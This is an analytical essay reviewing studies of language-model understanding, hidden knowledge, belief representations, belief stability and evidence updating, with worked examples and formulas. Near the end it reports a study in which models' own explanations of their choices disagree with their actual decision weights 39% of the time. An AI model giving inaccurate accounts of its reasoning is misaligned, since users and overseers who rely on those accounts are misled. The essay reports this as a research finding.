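If a person says that the ball goes on the box, we hardly need to ask her whether the sphere goes on the cube. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams depend on this sort of shortcut. A few questions can show that a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

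Let f be an interpretation of a concept, which sorts possible definitions and examples into valid and invalid, and let f* be the correct one. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept. But a model might misunderstand it in a way that no person would, and could then answer every keystone question correctly but still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

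"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. It then tested whether models that had defined a concept correctly could also use it. The potemkin rate is the share of answers in this second test that were wrong. For classification, where guessing gets half the answers right, the paper doubles this share so that 1 means no better than chance.

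| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

In a second test, models that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and marked the answers. They also marked answers they had deliberately made slightly wrong. In one case, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, which is also a doubled figure, so the marks were wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound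 because a model may approve its own mistakes.

Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how people scored on the same tasks. This weakens the comparison with people, since students can often define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to spot an example. The models they tested are also old, and the strongest models of 2026 may do much better.

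Their main argument doesn't depend on these rates. A score on an exam designed for people supports the usual conclusion only if the model's possible mistakes resemble people's, and GPT-4's answers about the sphere and the cube show that they may not. Models may still know things, but the tester should directly check each use she cares about, without assuming that success at one implies success at the others. A model might also fail an exam question for a reason that would never affect a person, so failure can mislead her too.

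### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found what looks like the opposite problem, in which a model seems to know an answer that it practically never gives. They define knowledge by how a model ranks possible answers. For a question with some right and some wrong answers,

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

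A model knows the answer perfectly if K is 1. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, though the experiment used only one wording per question.

K depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, such as its probability of generating an answer, or of writing "True" when that answer is proposed. An internal score comes from a probe that reads the model's activations as it processes the question and a proposed answer. If the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score, the model has hidden knowledge.

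One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, ranked six answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of giving it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | almost 0 | 0.002 |
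| BMW engines | No | almost 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | almost 0 | 0.465 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight right-wrong pairs. K is 3/8 when the answers are ranked by the model's probability of giving them, because "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none. K is 1 when they are ranked by the probe's score, because both right answers rank above all four wrong ones.

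Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, drawing 1,000 answers to each question. K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave it in 1,000 answers.

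This is a problem for Yildirim and Paul, who define instrumental knowledge by what a model can do. In practice, Gemma can't give the answer "Volvo Buses", so on their account it seems not to know it. Yet something in the network distinguishes that answer from the wrong ones. If that is knowledge, the model doesn't have it by virtue of being able to answer the question.

When Gekhman and colleagues had Gemma judge the suggested answers in words, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. Only the probe could separate them, and the researchers had trained it on other questions to recognise signs of a right answer. A defender of the ability view could say that recognising an answer is an ability too, but it might be better to credit that ability to the model and the probe together. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers did raise accuracy, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy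 rose to 32% when the researchers also added the right answer whenever the model had failed to produce it.

Ranking an answer first is also different from believing it. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 probability of being correct. A person who thought an answer was more likely than the alternatives, but still probably wrong, would not usually claim to know it. K measures whether the model has the information to separate right answers from wrong ones, which may be less than knowledge.

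### Stored facts and reasoning

Some apparently hidden knowledge may only need a different prompt. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when it sees the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they didn't know roughly a quarter to a third of them. When reasoning models were allowed to reason, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't otherwise know. They recovered only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded, so in most cases reasoning probably helped them recall the answer rather than work it out.

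*Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two explanations for why writing out its reasoning can help a model recall a fact. Writing more tokens gives the network more computation before it has to answer, and recalling related facts can lead it to the right answer. A model might remember the Boardwalk club after recalling that Oasis came from Manchester. But if it invents a false fact along the way, its answer is less likely to be right.

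These results help the ability view. Harding and Sharadin hold that what a model can do depends on the background conditions, and time to reason is a reasonable condition to allow. A woman who needs a moment to remember a name still knows it. The tester should say whether the model was allowed to reason before answering. Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed the test on 11–12% of the facts, though they had encoded most of the facts they missed. For those facts, a defender of the ability view has to find another condition under which the models would succeed, or deny that they know them.

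### When an inner state counts as a belief

Whether hidden knowledge counts as knowledge also depends on whether the model believes the answer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating an inner state as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy, meaning that the state should usually match the truth on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Accuracy isn't enough, because a probe may be detecting some other property that goes along with truth in a typical set of test sentences, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that identified true sentences more than 80% of the time. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to 40–60%, so the probes had not found a representation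 of truth.

The second condition, coherence, rules out some such cases. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the mark. The third condition, uniformity, requires the same kind of state to mark truth across subjects, so that a probe trained on sentences about cities also works on sentences about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because it makes beliefs easier to find. Uniformity is the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief itself, since a model could have beliefs about both cities and medicine but store them differently.

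The last condition, use, requires the state to guide what the model does. Suppose a model has a state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and someone going out in the rain asks it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers edit the state to mark the sentence as false, the model should become less likely to recommend the umbrella.

Gemma's ranking of "Volvo Buses" does badly on this condition because it doesn't lead Gemma to give that answer, or even to prefer it to "BMW Group" when judging the two in words. The ranking doesn't meet Paul's definition of an instrumental belief either, which also requires a state that guides the system in its task. Gemma therefore seems to have information about who makes the bus without believing it. A researcher could challenge this conclusion by showing that the same state guides Gemma in some other task.

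### How firmly a model holds a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure a related kind of stability, which is how well a belief survives alongside everything else that the model doesn't reject. A model may be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. For a belief p,

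stability of p = number of statements x for which P(p | x) > t / number of statements x,

where x ranges over the other statements that the model believes or is undecided about, and t is the lowest probability at which it believes anything in that subject. If there are 200 such statements and p stays above the threshold given 150 of them, its stability is 0.75. Dies and colleagues estimate P(p | x) by having a probe read the model's activations for a sentence of the form "Given x, p".

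They tested 12 models on three subjects. Typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. They then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. In 83.3% of the model-subject combinations, less stable beliefs shifted more on average than more stable beliefs held with similar confidence. So a tester who measures only confidence will miss some beliefs that the model would give up under pressure.

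A model could firmly hold a false belief, so stability doesn't guarantee truth. A model should also change its beliefs when it has good reason to. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether models do this by giving them different kinds of evidence. Helpful evidence made them more confident, as it should. But an irrelevant passage reduced GPT-3.5's stated confidence on science questions from 85% to 71%, and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. GPT-3.5 is much weaker than current models, but the test is still good, because someone who knows a fact shouldn't lose confidence in it after reading about something else.

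It is also possible to test whether beliefs guide decisions without looking inside the model. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. From each model's earlier choices, they estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute. If d is the difference between the two options on an attribute and β is its weight, then

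log(P(A) / P(B)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

These weights predicted 80.4% of the choices in new cases, so the models had fairly consistent priorities. When Freedman and Toni asked each model which attribute had mattered most, its answer agreed with the weights only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be due to errors in the estimated weights, which failed to predict about a fifth of the choices.

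The experiment concerns priorities more than facts, but a tester can use the same approach for facts. To find out whether a model's belief that a drug is unsafe affects its recommendations, she can change the information about the drug's safety and see whether the recommendations change. The model's own explanation of its choice is weaker evidence.
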